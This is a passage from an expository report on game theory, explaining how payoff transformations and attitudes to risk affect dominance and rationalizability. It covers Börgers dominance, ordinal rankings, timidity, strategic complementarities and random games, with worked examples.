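Curello and colleagues also consider changes that mix columns, such as an insurance policy that gives each row its average payoff in every column. Suppose that two rows pay the same in L, but the change makes one of them better there because of what it pays in R. If the player has ruled out R, neither row dominates the other before the change, but one does afterwards. So such a change doesn't always enlarge the undominated set. It doesn't always shrink the set either, but this is harder to prove, and the proof requires that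 payoffs can be any real numbers. If payoffs have to be whole numbers, some changes that mix columns always shrink the set.

The full conditions, which apply when there are at least two columns, are as follows:

- The set of strategies that nothing weakly dominates grows or stays the same in every problem exactly when the change applies a separate function in each column, and these functions are either all concave and strictly increasing or all constant.
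- For strict dominance, the concave functions need only be weakly increasing. The set also never shrinks if the functions are constant in all columns but one and weakly increasing in that one.
- Either set shrinks or stays the same in every problem exactly when the change applies a separate function in each column and these functions are all convex and strictly increasing.

A change that preserves the undominated set in every problem must meet the conditions for both enlarging and shrinking it. Shrinking requires strictly increasing functions, which rules out constant ones. The function in each column must also be both concave and convex, so it is a straight line with a positive slope. The only changes that always preserve mixed dominance are therefore positive affine ones, chosen separately for each column. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities contain more information than mixed dominance uses,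 because they also let us compare a payoff difference in one column with a difference in another.

The requirement has to hold in every problem, because a change that isn't affine can still leave dominance unchanged in a particular one. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 isn't an affine change, for example, but the coin toss dominates B either way. The requirement also covers problems in which some columns have been left out. In an application to welfare economics, the columns are people and the rows are allocations of some resource. The allocations that nothing weakly dominates then form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no lottery over allocations would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

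Curello and colleagues point out that this frontier doesn't always shrink when people start to care about each other, because each person's new payoff depends on other people's old ones. Suppose that Ann and Ben get 2 and 0 from one allocation and 1 and 4 from another, and that each then adds half of the other's payoff to their own. If we consider only Ann, the first allocation is better before the change (2 against 1) and the second is better afterwards (3 against 2). This counterexample depends on leaving Ben out. If we consider both people, this kind of altruism can shrink the frontier but never add to it, since anything that used to help one of them without harming the other now helps both.

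### Pure dominance and pooled payoffs

If only pure strategies can dominate, the shape of the function no longer matters. Curello and colleagues prove that a payoff change never removes a strategy, in any problem, from the set that no pure strategy strictly dominates if and only if it applies a separate weakly increasing function in each column. The change preserves the set in every problem exactly when these functions are strictly increasing, as in the last row of the first table.

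A change can make a row's new payoff in one column depend on its payoff in another and still always shrink the set, as long as a higher payoff in a column always remains higher. Suppose there are two columns, and we add 1 to a row's payoff in the first column if that payoff is positive, or if it is zero and the row's payoff in the second column is positive. Higher payoffs remain higher, but two rows that tied at zero in the first column may no longer tie. Such a change must be discontinuous, because a continuous change that keeps higher payoffs higher has to treat each column separately.

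Weak dominance is more sensitive than strict dominance to changes that make unequal payoffs equal. Suppose one strategy gives 2 in column L and 1 in column R, and another gives 1 in L and 3 in R. Neither dominates the other. If a coarser ranking treats 1 and 2 as equal, the strategies tie in L and the second is still better in R, so it weakly dominates the first. The same can happen whenever a change makes two payoffs equal in one column but leaves payoffs in another column unequal.

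Pooling can remove strict dominance by a pure strategy but can't create it, because a payoff that is higher after pooling must have been higher before. For example, a strategy that always yields 2 strictly dominates one that always yields 1, but not after pooling treats 1 and 2 as equally good.

When mixed strategies are allowed, the effect of treating different payoffs as equal depends on which payoffs are merged. Replacing every payoff above 2 with 2 is a concave change, so it never creates strict dominance. It can still create weak dominance: strategies that pay (3, 1) and (2, 2) become (2, 1) and (2, 2), and the second now weakly dominates the first. Merging payoffs at the bottom of the scale can also create strict dominance. If three strategies pay (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and we replace every 2 with 1, the third strategy then pays 1 in each column. A coin toss between the first two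 still has an expected payoff of 2 in each column, so it now strictly dominates the third.

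## Dominance that holds for every utility function with the same ranking

In the betting game, Column can rule out B if he knows that γ is below 1, but he can't infer that from Row's ranking of the outcomes. In *Pure Strategy Dominance*, Börgers (1993) asked what players can work out when everyone's rationality and ranking of the outcomes are common knowledge but their attitudes to risk are not. Epstein (1997) points out in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium* that this reduces an asymmetry in the standard theory, which allows players to be unsure of each other's beliefs but not of each other's utilities.

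Row still maximises her expected payoff, but Column knows only how she ranks the outcomes, not her cardinal payoffs. He can rule out one of her strategies only if it isn't a best reply to any belief under any compatible utility function, meaning one that preserves her ranking.

### A test that uses only pure strategies

Börgers found that one can identify these strategies without calculating any expected payoffs. A strategy is Börgers-dominated if, on every non-empty set of columns, some pure strategy weakly dominates it. Different strategies can do this on different sets. Consider a player with three strategies:

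| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

Strategy y is better than x on L alone, z is better than x on R alone, and both weakly dominate x on the two columns together. Strategy x is therefore Börgers-dominated, although neither y nor z strictly dominates it. A rational player never chooses x, because she must give at least one column some chance, and y is better than x if she gives L any chance, while z is better if she gives R any chance.

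B is not Börgers-dominated in the betting game. T is better than B on L but worse on R, and M is the reverse, so neither dominates B on the two columns together.

In a game with n columns, we can test whether a strategy is Börgers-dominated without checking all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of columns. We start with every column and look for a pure strategy that weakly dominates the given one. If there is one, we cross out the columns where it is strictly better and repeat the search on the rest. The given strategy is Börgers-dominated exactly when this process crosses out every column. If it does, then for any non-empty set of columns, there is a first round that crosses out one of them. The strategy found in that round is at least as good on the whole set and strictly better in the crossed-out column, so it weakly dominates the given strategy on that set.

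### The theorem

In a finite game, a strategy escapes Börgers dominance exactly when some compatible utility function and some belief make it a best reply.

For one half of the proof, suppose that strategy r is a best reply to some belief under some compatible utility function, and let C be the set of columns to which the belief gives positive probability. If a pure strategy weakly dominated r on C, it would be at least as good as r in all these columns and better in at least one, so it would have higher expected utility and r would not be a best reply. Therefore no pure strategy weakly dominates r on C, and r is not Börgers-dominated.

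For the other half, suppose that no pure strategy weakly dominates r on some set of columns C. We need a utility function and a belief that make r a best reply. Number the player's outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on from worst to best, with the same number for outcomes she likes equally, and let n(s, c) be the number of the outcome that strategy s gives in column c. Let K be the number of columns in the game, or 2 if there is only one. Then define

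u(s, c) = −K^(−n(s, c)).

Better outcomes have higher utility, so u is compatible with the ranking. It is also very risk-averse, because each step up the ranking is worth K times as much as the next one. For the belief, give each column c in C a probability proportional to K^(n(r, c)), and give the other columns none. The expected gain from switching from r to another strategy s is then proportional to

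Σ (1 − K^(n(r, c) − n(s, c))),

where the sum runs over the columns in C. A column where s is better than r adds less than 1 to the sum, a tie adds nothing, and a column where s is worse subtracts at least K − 1. If s is worse than r in some column of C, at most K − 1 other columns can make up for it, and each of them adds less than 1, so the sum is negative. If s is never worse on C, it must tie with r throughout, since it doesn't weakly dominate r there, and the sum is 0. Either way the player gains nothing by switching, so r is a best reply.

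Gafarov and Salcedo use the same family of utility functions to study when pure and mixed dominance coincide. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, gives a different proof, by induction on the number of columns. It also works by assigning very low utilities to bad outcomes.

For B in the betting game, the construction assigns ranks 1, 2 and 3 to losing, the safe payoff and winning. With K = 2, their utilities are −1/2, −1/4 and −1/8. Rescaling so that losing is worth 0 and winning 2 makes the safe payoff γ equal to 4/3. B has the same rank in both columns, so the belief assigns probability 1/2 to each column, and both bets have an expected payoff of 1, which is less than γ.

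The definition and the first half of the proof compare outcomes only within a column, and the utility function in the second half preserves the ranking of all the cells. The result is therefore the same whether players know each other's full rankings or only how each player ranks strategies within each column.

### Mixed dominance under every compatible utility function

By Pearce's lemma, the theorem also means that a strategy is Börgers-dominated exactly when, under every compatible utility function, some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

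For x, a coin toss between y and z works whatever the utilities are. In other games the mixture has to change with the utility function:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 |
| s | 2 | 1 |
| t | 0 | 2 |

Strategy s weakly dominates r on both columns together and on L alone, and t is better than r on R alone, so r is Börgers-dominated. A mixture of s and t that strictly dominates r needs some weight on t, because s only ties with r in column R, but too much weight on t makes the mixture no better than r in column L. The weight on t must be below 1/2 if the payoffs in the table are utilities, and below 1/100 if the worst outcome has a utility of −98 instead of 0. However bad the worst outcome is, the mixture strictly dominates r if the weight on t is positive and small enough.

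### Between strict and weak dominance

If one pure strategy strictly dominates another, it does so on every set of columns, so the dominated strategy is also Börgers-dominated. If a strategy is Börgers-dominated, some pure strategy weakly dominates it on all columns. Börgers dominance therefore lies between strict and weak dominance by a pure strategy and, as Guarino notes, is equivalent to neither. For example, strategy x is Börgers-dominated, but no pure strategy strictly dominates it. In the five-row game at the start, row a weakly dominates row d, but no row gives a higher payoff than d in column L, so d is not Börgers-dominated.

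Börgers dominance differs from strict pure dominance only because of ties. If no other strategy ties with r in any column, then a strategy that weakly dominates r on all the columns is better than r in every column, so it strictly dominates r. In games without ties within a column, the theorem therefore implies that any strategy not strictly dominated by a pure strategy is a best reply for a player with the given ranking, some attitude to risk and some belief.

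### Repeating the removal

Since rationality and the rankings are common knowledge, players can remove Börgers-dominated strategies, then look for more in the smaller game, and repeat. Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, calls Börgers dominance "inherent dominance" and gives a short proof that the order of removal doesn't affect which strategies are left. The main step shows that if a Börgers-dominated strategy r remains after players remove other such strategies, it is still Börgers-dominated. For any set of the remaining columns in a finite game, some strategy weakly dominates r on that set and is not itself weakly dominated there. That strategy is not Börgers-dominated, so nobody has removed it, and it still weakly dominates r. In contrast, the order in which players remove weakly dominated strategies can affect which ones are left.

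In the betting game, nothing is Börgers-dominated for either player, so all six cells remain possible whatever γ is.

### Players who do not maximise expected utility

Ledyard (1986) asked a similar question before Börgers did, about Bayesian games, in which players have private information and assign prior probabilities to what the others might know. *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* shows that, if the priors are positive, almost any undominated behaviour is an equilibrium of such a game after a suitable increasing change of each player's utilities. This is more demanding than Börgers's problem in one way, because the priors and the other players' equilibrium strategies determine what each player expects, so only the utilities can be adjusted.

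Ledyard and Börgers let the utility function vary but keep expected utility, which Epstein relaxes as well. People who are probabilistically sophisticated, in Machina and Schmeidler's sense, have probabilistic beliefs and prefer a gamble that improves their chances of good outcomes, but they need not rank gambles by expected utility. They can, for example, make the choices in the Allais paradox, which violate the independence condition. Epstein shows that replacing expected utility with this looser requirement does not change Börgers's set of rationalizable strategies. If s weakly dominates r on the columns that a player considers possible, s offers better chances of good outcomes, so any probabilistically sophisticated player prefers it.

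Lo (2000), in *Rationalizability and the Savage Axioms*, extends the result to players whose beliefs may not be probabilistic. With finitely many strategies and columns, an observer who sees someone's choice can't tell an expected-utility maximiser from anyone else who satisfies Savage's axiom P3. This axiom requires that replacing an outcome with a better one makes a strategy more attractive, unless the change is only in columns the player has ruled out. Suppose s weakly dominates r on the columns a player has not ruled out. Changing r's outcomes into those of s, one column at a time, never makes r less attractive and at least once makes it more attractive. She therefore prefers s, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

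Players who dislike ambiguity, such as those who use the maxmin criterion (also called the multiple-priors model), can violate P3. If such a player considers every distribution over L and R possible, then x, y and z in the first example all have a lowest expected utility of 0, so she is willing to choose x even though it is Börgers-dominated. Epstein therefore finds a different set of rationalizable strategies for this model.

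At the other extreme, Epstein assumes only that a player prefers one strategy to another if it is better in every column. The strategies that such players never choose are exactly those that a pure strategy strictly dominates. To see why, suppose no pure strategy strictly dominates r. A player could then score each strategy by subtracting r's payoff from its payoff in each column and taking the smallest difference. Strategy r scores 0, and no other strategy scores more because each does no better than r in at least one column, so r is a best choice for this player.

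Chen and Luo (2009), in *Rationalizability in general settings*, reach a different conclusion because they let players choose mixtures. Their example is the betting game with every payoff halved and γ below 1. Someone with multiple priors may choose the safe strategy if the only alternatives are the two bets. But if a fair coin toss is also available, and counts as a strategy that pays its average in each column, it is better than the safe strategy whichever column occurs. Chen and Luo prove that repeated strict dominance then gives the rationalizable strategies for a wide range of preferences. They make three main assumptions:

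- the range includes all expected-utility preferences;
- players prefer a strategy that is better in every column;
- for any two strategies and any weights, a third strategy pays at least their weighted average in every column.

The third condition holds in finite games with mixed strategies and in the standard Cournot model, where firms choose how much to produce, but generally not in finite games with only pure strategies. The theorem also takes payoffs as given numbers that can be averaged, so it still depends on the utility scale even though it doesn't require expected utility.

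### Games played over time

Guarino extends Börgers's theorem to games in which players move in turn and can learn from earlier moves. Each player has a belief at every point where she might have to move, and she updates it by the usual rules of probability whenever she can. A strategy is sequentially rational if a single compatible utility function and a single such system of beliefs make it optimal at every decision point that the strategy allows her to reach. Guarino proves that this holds exactly when the strategy is not Börgers-dominated at any of these points, counting only the strategies and columns that lead there. This result requires Savage's sure-thing principle in addition to Lo's axiom. Under the sure-thing principle, a comparison between two strategies ignores any columns where they have the same outcome.

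Removing such strategies repeatedly captures forward induction, the practice of interpreting earlier moves as part of a sensible plan if possible. In one of Guarino's examples, Ann can take an outside option that gives her and Bob 2 each, or go in and play this game with him:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Going in and then playing D gives Ann at most 1, which is worse than the outside option. If she goes in, Bob can therefore infer that she intends to play T, so he plays L. Ann foresees this, so she goes in and gets 3. Every step compares two outcomes for the same player, so the argument doesn't require knowing the players' risk attitudes.

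Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last moves and working towards the first. Battigalli proved in 1997 that forward and backward induction lead to the same outcome in games where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and have no relevant ties, meaning that no player is indifferent between two endings when her own move decides between them. That proof used cardinal payoffs, but Guarino obtains the result from rankings alone, which is the natural setting because attitudes to risk shouldn't matter in these games.

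The players' plans can still differ between backward and forward induction, as in a game that Guarino takes from Philip Reny. Ann and Bob take turns, starting with Ann, and each can stop or continue. Stopping at the first, second, third or fourth move gives them (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) or (0, 3), with Ann's payoff first, and if nobody stops they get (4, 0). By backward induction, Bob would stop at the last move, so Ann would stop at the third to avoid getting 0, Bob would stop at the second, and Ann stops at once. By forward induction, Ann would never continue in order to stop at the third move, because that gives her 2 instead of the 3 she gets by stopping at once. If she did continue, Bob would infer that she meant to go on to the end, so he would continue too and get 3 by stopping at the last move. Ann still does best to stop at once, but Bob now plans to continue at his first move instead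 of stopping.

Guarino applies the result to a sequence of majority votes between pairs of alternatives, with voters voting in a fixed order. Political scientists usually know at most how voters rank the alternatives, so a solution that depended on voters' attitudes to risk would be of little use to them.

### How much do players know about each other's utilities?

One can object that assuming players know nothing about each other's attitudes to risk is as extreme as assuming they know everything. In a version of the betting game with ten columns and ten bets, each bet loses in a different column and wins in the other nine. A winning bet pays 2, a losing bet pays 0 and the safe strategy pays γ. Choosing a bet at random has an expected payoff of 1.8 in every column, so the safe strategy is a best reply to some belief only if γ is at least 1.8. Row would then have to prefer the safe strategy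 to every gamble between winning and losing that gave her less than a 90% chance of winning. Few people are that cautious, but the safe strategy is not Börgers-dominated, so a Column who knows only Row's ranking cannot rule it out.

The theorem shows what one can predict from rankings and rationality without knowing the players' attitudes to risk. Anyone who predicts that Row will bet in the ten-column game is assuming something about how cautious she is, and has to defend that assumption. The standard reasoning assumes more, since, as Bonanno's textbook points out, it requires both players' attitudes to risk to be common knowledge. Guarino adds a practical reason for doing without such knowledge. An experimenter can measure people's attitudes to risk with a series of lotteries, but those attitudes may not carry over to a game, where people may also care about what the other player gets.

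I think the objection is right about people, who usually know something about each other, and the reply is right about the theorem.

Partial knowledge is often enough, because anything ruled out for one utility function is also ruled out for every less risk-averse one, as *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) notes. In the ten-column game, Column can therefore rule out the safe strategy without knowing γ, as long as he knows that Row would rather have a 90% chance of winning than the safe payoff.

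Knowing only the rankings loses more in some games than in others. In the two-column betting game with γ = 0.8, the rankings alone leave six possible outcomes, while the full utilities leave one. But *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) reports simulations of randomly generated games in which pure and mixed dominance gave similar results, both in how often repeated removal solved the game and in how many strategies survived. The payoffs came from commonly used distributions, which apparently build in enough risk aversion that mixed strategies dominate few strategies that pure ones don't.

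## When the ranking alone settles which strategies survive

Each utility function compatible with the ranking has its own set of rationalizable strategies. Weinstein found that the set for extremely risk-averse players contains all the others, and the set for extremely risk-seeking players lies inside all the others. If these two sets are the same, attitudes to risk don't affect which strategies survive.

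### The largest and smallest sets

We can make a player with payoffs u more risk-averse by replacing each payoff with −exp(−ku), where k > 0. A higher k means more risk aversion, so the rationalizable set never shrinks as k rises for every player. In a finite game it eventually stops growing, because there are only finitely many strategies.

The proof of Börgers's theorem used utilities that make each step up the ranking worth much less than the one before, and a high k has the same effect here. Let m be the number of columns and δ the smallest difference between two unequal payoffs of the player in the same column. If there is a set of columns on which no pure strategy weakly dominates r, then r is a best reply once exp(kδ) is at least m. The supporting belief gives each column c in the set a probability proportional to exp(k·u(r, c)). Every strategy that isn't Börgers-dominated is then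 a best reply to some belief, while a Börgers-dominated strategy is never a best reply under any compatible utility function. The same k works in later rounds, because removing strategies can't increase m or reduce δ. The rationalizable strategies are therefore those that survive repeated removal of Börgers-dominated strategies, and no compatible utility function leaves more.

For risk-seeking players, we can use exp(ku) instead. Suppose that r is not a best reply to any single column. For each column, pick a best reply, and mix these picks with probability 1/m each. In any column c, the mixture puts a weight of at least 1/m on a strategy whose original payoff is at least δ higher than r's. The other strategies in the mixture have positive transformed payoffs, so the mixture's expected payoff is at least exp(k·u(r, c))·exp(kδ)/m. If exp(kδ) is greater than m, the mixture strictly dominates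 r. A strategy that is a best reply to a single column survives whatever the utilities are. Only the point-rationalizable strategies remain, and no compatible utility function leaves fewer.

*Dominance Solvability in Random Games* states both limits for games without ties. In those games, Börgers dominance is the same as strict dominance by a pure strategy, so repeated elimination by strict pure dominance gives the largest set. The derivation above also covers games with ties, where strict pure dominance can leave strategies that Börgers dominance removes, as in the earlier example with payoffs of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the risk-seeking end, ties need no special treatment, because a strategy that ties for best in a column is still a best reply to that column.

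All compatible utility functions give the same rationalizable strategies exactly when the two limits coincide. In the betting game, all five strategies survive at one limit and only T and L at the other. A moderate change in Row's utilities is enough to switch between these outcomes. If γ starts at 0.8, replacing Row's payoffs by −exp(−ku) makes B rationalizable once k reaches about 0.41. If γ starts at 1.4, replacing them by exp(ku) removes B once k exceeds about 0.9. In the five-row game at the start of the report, only whether row c survives depends on the utilities, because rows a, b and d are best replies to single columns and always survive, and row e never does.

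### How much risk aversion makes pure dominance enough

Gafarov and Salcedo, whose article appeared in the *Economic Theory Bulletin* in 2015, asked when a given utility function makes pure and mixed dominance equivalent. They assume that there are no ties within a column, and they measure risk aversion by what they call timidity. The timidity of strategy r in column c is

τ(r, c) = (u(r, c) − u⁻(r, c)) / (ū(c) − u(r, c)),

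where u⁻(r, c) is the next payoff below r's in that column and ū(c) is the highest payoff there. The numerator is what the player loses by slipping one place down the column, and the denominator is what she gains by moving to the top. The usual Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion looks only at small moves in both directions.

Let K be the smaller of the number of the player's strategies and the number of columns. Gafarov and Salcedo show that if timidity is always at least K − 1, a mixture strictly dominates a strategy only if one of the pure strategies in the mixture also strictly dominates it. The condition matters only where a strategy is neither the best nor the worst in a column.

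The first step of the proof is to show that a dominating mixture never needs more than K strategies. It can't use more than the player has. If it uses more strategies than there are columns, m, we can shift its weights so that its payoff changes by the same amount in every column. The shift must satisfy one condition to keep the total weight at 1 and m − 1 more to make the changes equal, so with more than m weights a nonzero shift always exists. We shift the weights in the direction in which payoffs don't fall until one of them reaches zero, and repeat this until there are no more strategies than columns. Long (2024), in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*, derives a bound of this kind for two-player games and shows that it is tight.

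In the betting game with ten columns and ten bets, each bet loses in a different column. If the safe strategy pays 1.79, a mixture needs all ten bets to dominate it. Each bet's weight must be below 0.105, and with only nine bets, at least one would have a weight of 1/9 (about 0.111) or more.

For the second step, suppose that a mixture of at most K strategies, none of them r, contains no strategy that strictly dominates r. Some strategy s in the mixture has weight at least 1/K. There are no ties, so s is worse than r in some column c. Let w be the total weight on strategies worse than r in c. Compared with r, the mixture loses at least w(u(r, c) − u⁻(r, c)) from these strategies and gains at most (1 − w)(ū(c) − u(r, c)) from the others. The loss is at least as large as the gain if τ(r, c) is at least (1 − w)/w. This ratio is at most K − 1, because w is at least 1/K, so the mixture doesn't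 dominate r.

In the betting game K is 2, and B has a timidity of γ/(2 − γ) in both columns. This is at least 1 exactly when γ is at least 1, which matches the earlier calculation. In the ten-column version K is 10, so the threshold is 9, and γ/(2 − γ) reaches 9 at γ = 1.8. The bets tie with each other here, but the proof requires only that none of them ties with the safe strategy.

Timidity can be below the threshold even when no mixture dominates any strategy. If B's payoffs were 0.5 in column L and 1.8 in column R, its timidity in L would be only 1/3. But its payoffs would add up to 2.3, while those of any mixture of T and M add up to 2, so no such mixture could dominate B.

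A utility function that meets the condition also meets it in every later round of removal, because removing strategies can only lengthen the step down to the next payoff and shorten the distance to the top. Every finite ranking without ties within a column has such a utility function, such as the one in the proof of Börgers's theorem. But the threshold rises with the size of the game. With ten strategies and ten columns, the loss from dropping one place has to be nine times the gain from moving all the way to the top, which is a lot to assume about an ordinary person.

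### Two strategies or two payoff levels

Some games require no assumption about risk aversion. The simplest are those in which every player has only two strategies. In each column, the advantage of a mixture of r and s over r is the advantage of s over r multiplied by the weight on s. The mixture therefore strictly dominates r only if s does. If s doesn't, r is at least as good as s in some column, so it is a best reply to that column. The largest and smallest rationalizable sets are then identical, however many players there are. It is not enough for only one player to have two strategies. In the betting game, Column has only L and R, but Row's attitude to risk still determines whether R can be ruled out.

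The ranking alone settles which strategies survive, however many there are, if each player has at most two different payoffs in any column. This happens, for example, when players care only about whether they win. The two payoffs may differ from column to column. Any increasing change of two numbers has the same effect on them as some positive affine change, and we have seen that a separate positive affine change in each column preserves mixed dominance. All utility functions compatible with the ranking therefore agree on which strategies are dominated.

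We can also say which strategies survive. A strategy survives if it has the higher of the two payoffs in some column, or if all strategies tie there, because it is then a best reply to that column. Otherwise it has the lower payoff in every column, and any mixture that gives every strategy some weight strictly dominates it. Sometimes no pure strategy strictly dominates it, as in the example with payoffs of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ranking still settles which strategies survive there, but removing only those that a pure strategy strictly dominates would leave (0, 0) in place.

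The betting game has three payoffs in each column, the fewest that allow the scale to matter.

### Choosing a number from an interval

Economists often study games in which each player chooses a number, such as a price or a quantity. Suppose that each player chooses from a closed interval and that payoffs are continuous. Suppose also that, whatever the others do, a player's payoff rises as her own number approaches a single best choice and falls beyond it. On an interval, this second assumption is equivalent to payoffs being strictly quasiconcave in one's own action. Hervé Moulin called such games "nice games". A strictly increasing transformation of a player's payoffs doesn't change her best choice or where her payoffs rise and fall, so strict quasiconcavity depends only on the ranking.

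As the other players move gradually from one column to another, a player's best choice moves without jumps, so her best choices fill an interval, say from a to b. Any number below a is less than her best choice in every column, so a gives her a higher payoff in every column and strictly dominates it. In the same way, b strictly dominates every number above b. Each number from a to b is a best reply to some column, so no mixed strategy can strictly dominate it. The players' remaining options are again intervals, so the same argument applies in each later round.

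For instance, suppose two people each choose a number from 0 to 4, and each wants to be as close as possible to 1 plus half the other's number. The best choices run from 1 to 3, so the first round removes all other numbers. The second round leaves 1.5 to 2.5, and each further round halves the interval. Only 2 survives every round, no matter how much more the players dislike large misses than small ones.

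The opponents' action sets must be connected, meaning they have no gaps. Suppose a player chooses x between 0 and 1, and her opponent chooses L or R. Her payoff is x² against L and (1 − x)² against R. Both payoffs are strictly quasiconcave in x, with peaks at opposite ends of the interval. No pure strategy dominates x = 1/2, because any higher number is worse against R and any lower number is worse against L. But x = 1/2 gives her only 1/4 against either option, while a coin toss between 0 and 1 gives her an expected payoff of 1/2. For every x strictly between 0 and 1, some mixture of 0 and 1 strictly dominates x, because x² + (1 − x)² is less than 1.

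Taking the square root of every payoff gives x and 1 − x without changing the ranking. A player who thinks L and R equally likely now expects 1/2 from every choice, so every choice is a best reply. The utility scale matters here because her best choice jumps from 1 to 0 as the opponent switches from L to R.

Now let the opponent choose any y between 0 and 1, and let the player's payoff be (1 − |x − y|)². This equals x² when y = 1 and (1 − x)² when y = 0, so the game still includes the original columns. But every x, including x = 1/2, is now the best reply to y = x.

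The argument also needs the player's own choice to be one-dimensional. Suppose a player picks a point in a disc of radius 1, her opponent picks a point on its edge, and she wants to be close to the opponent's point. Moving away from the centre in any direction takes her further from the points on the opposite side, so no other point dominates the centre. If her payoff is minus the square of the distance, the centre is the best reply to the belief that all points on the edge are equally likely.

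Now suppose her payoff at distance d is exp(−3d), which ranks distances the same way. The centre gives her about 0.05 wherever the opponent is, while a random point on the edge gives her an expected payoff of about 0.11. The random point therefore strictly dominates the centre, so no belief makes the centre a best reply.

*Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* equates dominance by a pure strategy with never being a best reply, for convex action sets more generally. The disc is convex and the payoffs exp(−3d) are quasiconcave against every choice of the opponent, yet the equivalence fails there, so it must need a further condition. It holds if expected payoffs are quasiconcave under every belief, as they are when the actions are mixed strategies. But that condition involves averages across columns, so an increasing transformation of the payoffs can break it.

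### Strategic complementarities

In many games, players want to do more of something when others do more of it. For example, a firm may want to raise its price when its rivals raise theirs. In 1994 Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon defined such strategic complementarities using only rankings. When actions are numbers, the main condition is single crossing. If switching from a lower action to a higher one makes a player better off in one column, it must also make the player better off in any column where the others choose higher actions. If the switch leaves the player no worse off in the original column, it must also leave the player no worse off in those other columns.

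An older condition, increasing differences, requires that the gain from the switch not shrink when the others choose higher actions. If the gain is 5 in one column and 3 in a higher one, the payoffs violate increasing differences but satisfy single crossing. Rescaling payoffs by an increasing function can change which gain is larger, but not whether there is a gain.

With finitely many actions, single crossing lets us eliminate strategies from both ends. Let x be a player's lowest best reply to the column in which all the others choose their lowest actions. Any action below x is worse than x in that column and, by single crossing, in every other column, so x strictly dominates it. In the same way, the player's highest best reply to the highest column strictly dominates every action above it. Repeating these steps for every player narrows the range of actions until no more can be eliminated.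 At that point, each player's lowest remaining action is a best reply to the others' lowest remaining actions, so these actions form a Nash equilibrium. The highest remaining actions form another, unless they are the same.

Every rationalizable action therefore lies between the lowest and the highest pure equilibrium. If there is only one pure equilibrium, only its actions survive, whatever the players' attitudes to risk. Milgrom and Shannon also cover players who choose several things at once, such as a price and an advertising budget. This case needs a further ordinal condition, quasi-supermodularity, which requires a player's own choices to reinforce one another. *Ordinal Games* extends the approach to players whose preferences may have no numerical representation. Under suitable compactness and continuity conditions, these games also have a highest and a lowest equilibrium.

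If a game has more than one pure equilibrium, whether the strategies between them are rationalizable can depend on the utility scale. Suppose we order Row's strategies in the betting game as T, B, M and Column's as L, R. Moving from T to B to M makes Row worse off against L and better off against R, so her payoffs satisfy single crossing. If we change Column's preferences so that he prefers L against T and R against B or M, his payoffs also satisfy single crossing, and the pure equilibria are (T, L) and (M, R). T, M, L and R are then rationalizable for every γ, but B, which lies between T and M, is rationalizable only if γ is at least 1.

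### Games with perfect information

In chess, players move one at a time and see everything that has happened. Backward induction solves finite games of this kind using only the players' rankings of the endings, as long as there are no ties. The last player to move picks the ending she likes best. The player before her can work out which ending will follow each of his moves, so he also compares endings rather than gambles. The same is true at every earlier move, which is why Guarino could derive the outcome from rankings alone.

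Ties can make probabilities matter again. If the last player is indifferent between two endings but the player before her is not, he has to guess which one she will choose. If another of his moves leads to an ending he ranks between these two, his choice may depend on his attitude to risk.

Chance moves have a similar effect. Suppose Bob can either stop the game, which gives him 1, or let Ann decide. Ann can take a safe payoff of γ or toss a fair coin for 2 or 0. Bob gets 2 if she plays safe and 0 if she tosses the coin. If γ is 1.4, Ann would play safe, so Bob lets her decide. If γ is 0.8, she would toss the coin, so Bob stops the game. Bob never has to evaluate a gamble, and Ann ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, but her attitude to risk determines whether she gets to move.

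A game with only two possible results is an exception. If all that matters in backgammon is who wins, both players maximise their probability of winning under every utility function that ranks a win above a loss, even though the dice introduce chance. In ordinary scoring, however, some wins count double or triple. A player may then have to choose between a safer route to a single win and a riskier attempt at a double one, and the ranking of the results doesn't determine which she should prefer.

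### Random games

Most games don't belong to any of these classes, so one might ask how often the scale matters in a game not chosen for its structure. In *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, Noga Alon, Kirill Rudov and Leeat Yariv study two-player games with random rankings. For each strategy of the opponent, every order of a player's own strategies is equally likely, and all these orders are independent. Most of the analysis concerns pure dominance, which depends only on these rankings.

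Repeated pure dominance seldom reduces such a game to a single outcome. Suppose Row has two strategies and Column has n, of which k are undominated. The game is solvable if one of Row's strategies is better than the other against all k, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). Averaging over k gives a 75% chance that the game is solvable for n = 2, about 35% for n = 10 and about 11% for n = 100. Even so, dominance can greatly simplify these games. When Column has 100 strategies, only about five are undominated on average.

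In large square games, by contrast, one strategy is very unlikely to beat another in every column. If both players have 20 strategies, the probability that one of Row's strategies strictly dominates another is at most 20 × 19/2²⁰, or less than 0.04%, and the same bound holds for Column. Sufficiently risk-averse players can therefore almost never rule out a strategy.

Sufficiently risk-seeking players can rule out most strategies. Each player's best reply to any one of the opponent's strategies is equally likely to be any of the 20. Start from a row, take Column's best reply to it, then Row's best reply to that, and so on. The row is point-rationalizable exactly when this sequence eventually returns to it. The expected number of such rows is about 3.8, which is the sum, over k from 1 to 20, of the squared probability that k random draws with replacement from 20 objects are all different. With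 the same ranking, then, typically all 20 rows are rationalizable if the players are sufficiently risk-averse, but only about four are if they are sufficiently risk-seeking.

Alon, Rudov and Yariv also simulated mixed dominance, drawing payoffs from uniform and normal distributions. The results were close to those for pure dominance, even though the two limits are far apart. As with pure dominance, rationalizability rarely singles out one outcome, and when it does, it usually takes many rounds.

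In large square games with uniform payoffs, mixed dominance removes almost nothing because nearly every row is a best reply to some belief. Suppose each player has 100 strategies and every payoff is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Take any row, and suppose the row player expects only the 50 columns where that row's payoffs are highest, all equally likely. The row's average payoff over these columns is about 0.75. Any other row averages about 0.5 over them, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so it is very unlikely to do as well.

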